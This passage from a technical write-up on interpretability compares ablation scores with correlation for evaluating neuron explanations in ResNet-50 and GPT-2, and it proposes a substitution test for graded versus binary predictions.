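If the approximation holds, ablation scoring can't separate confidence from strength any better than correlation can, because two predictions with the same r get the same score. It would add information only where the model is more sensitive to some activations than to others. For example, if a later layer ignored weak activations and responded sharply to strong ones, errors about strength would matter more than their share of the variance suggests.

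### Scores from an image classifier

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* has the most detailed ablation results, for neurons near the output of the image classifier ResNet-50. Its version of the score replaces the divergence with the absolute change in the classifier's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct label:

$$1-\frac{\sum_{(x,y)}\big|L(f_{k\leftarrow cs+d}(x),y)-L(f(x),y)\big|}{\sum_{(x,y)}\big|L(f_{k\leftarrow\mu}(x),y)-L(f(x),y)\big|}$$

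where f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and the arrow means that the rescaled prediction, or the average μ, has replaced the activation of neuron k. The paper sets the constants c and d in two ways. One is the regression fit that Bills and colleagues used. The other adjusts c and d by gradient descent to make the ablation score itself as high as possible on a separate tenth of the images. That takes 100 passes backwards through the network for each neuron. The final scores come from 10,000 further images.

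The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the expected ablation score. For small errors, the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error rather than its square, so the score should be about 1 − √(1−r²) if the errors have a similar distribution with and without the predictions.

| Explanation | Correlation | Ablation score, regression fit | Ablation score, optimised fit | 1 − √(1−r²) |
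|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN (describes the top images) | 0.092 | 0.0092 | 0.0137 | 0.0042 |
| Network Dissection (matches labelled image regions) | 0.124 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 | 0.0077 |
| CLIP-Dissect (single label) | 0.187 | 0.0187 | 0.0215 | 0.0177 |
| Weighted list, from human labels | 0.292 | 0.0334 | 0.0433 | 0.0437 |
| Weighted list, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.0602 | 0.0727 | 0.0739 |

Even the best explanations remove only about 7 per cent of the disturbance caused by fixing the neuron at its average. The paper also finds a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores across all the methods, which the formula predicts, since it is close to r²/2 when r is small. The formula predicts the size of the regression-fit scores to within a factor of about two. It is too low for the weakest methods, perhaps because a few well-explained neurons raise their average ablation score more than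 their average correlation.

The optimised constants raise the scores by 15 to 49 per cent without changing the order of the methods. The correlation is the same under both fits, so the whole gain comes from calibration. The scale that best predicts a neuron's activation therefore isn't the one that best preserves the output.

Squared and absolute errors favour different predictions. If a unit has a 40 per cent chance of firing at 10 and otherwise stays at 0, predicting 4 minimises the expected squared error, but the average absolute error is 4.8, compared with 4 for a prediction of 0. A score based on the absolute change in loss may therefore penalise graded predictions that reflect uncertainty and favour yes-or-no predictions. The divergence used for language models behaves more like squared error, so it should favour predicting the expected value. Any comparison of graded and yes-or-no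 predictions should state which output measure it used, and preferably try both.

### A substitution test for strength

To find out whether graded predictions matter to the model, researchers could run it on the same text with each of these in place of the neuron's real activations:

1. The neuron's average activation, as the baseline.
2. The real activations reduced to two values, the average above the firing threshold and the average below it.
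3. The simulator's predictions reduced to two values at the best cutoff.
4. The simulator's graded chance of firing, with a constant strength.
5. The simulator's full graded predictions, rescaled with the monotone curve.

The cutoff, the averages and the curves should all come from separate text. It makes sense to start by reducing the real activations to two values, since this requires neither a simulator nor an explanation. If that version scores 0.95, the model's output barely depends on how strongly this neuron fires, and graded predictions can add little. Under the squared-error approximation, a rare feature with a relative spread κ of 0.5 would score 0.80, so strength would account for a fifth of its effect. The difference in score between the full graded predictions and the constant-strength version would then show how much of that fifth the simulator can recover.

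No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* substitutes only graded predictions, not thresholded ones. Quirke and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using features that can only be on or off. But they trained new networks with different features, so their results don't show what happens when the same feature's graded activations are reduced to on or off.

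The image classifier would be the easiest place to begin. Its average ablation scores have margins of error below 0.001, and rescaling takes only a few seconds per neuron in the layer near the output. By the formula in the table, a cutoff that lowered the correlation of the best weighted lists by 5 per cent would lower their ablation score by about 0.0075, which would be easy to detect. For GPT-2's neurons, at an average correlation of 0.160, a 10 per cent drop in correlation would lower the ablation score by only about 0.005. Detecting that would take many neurons, each with its own runs of the model.
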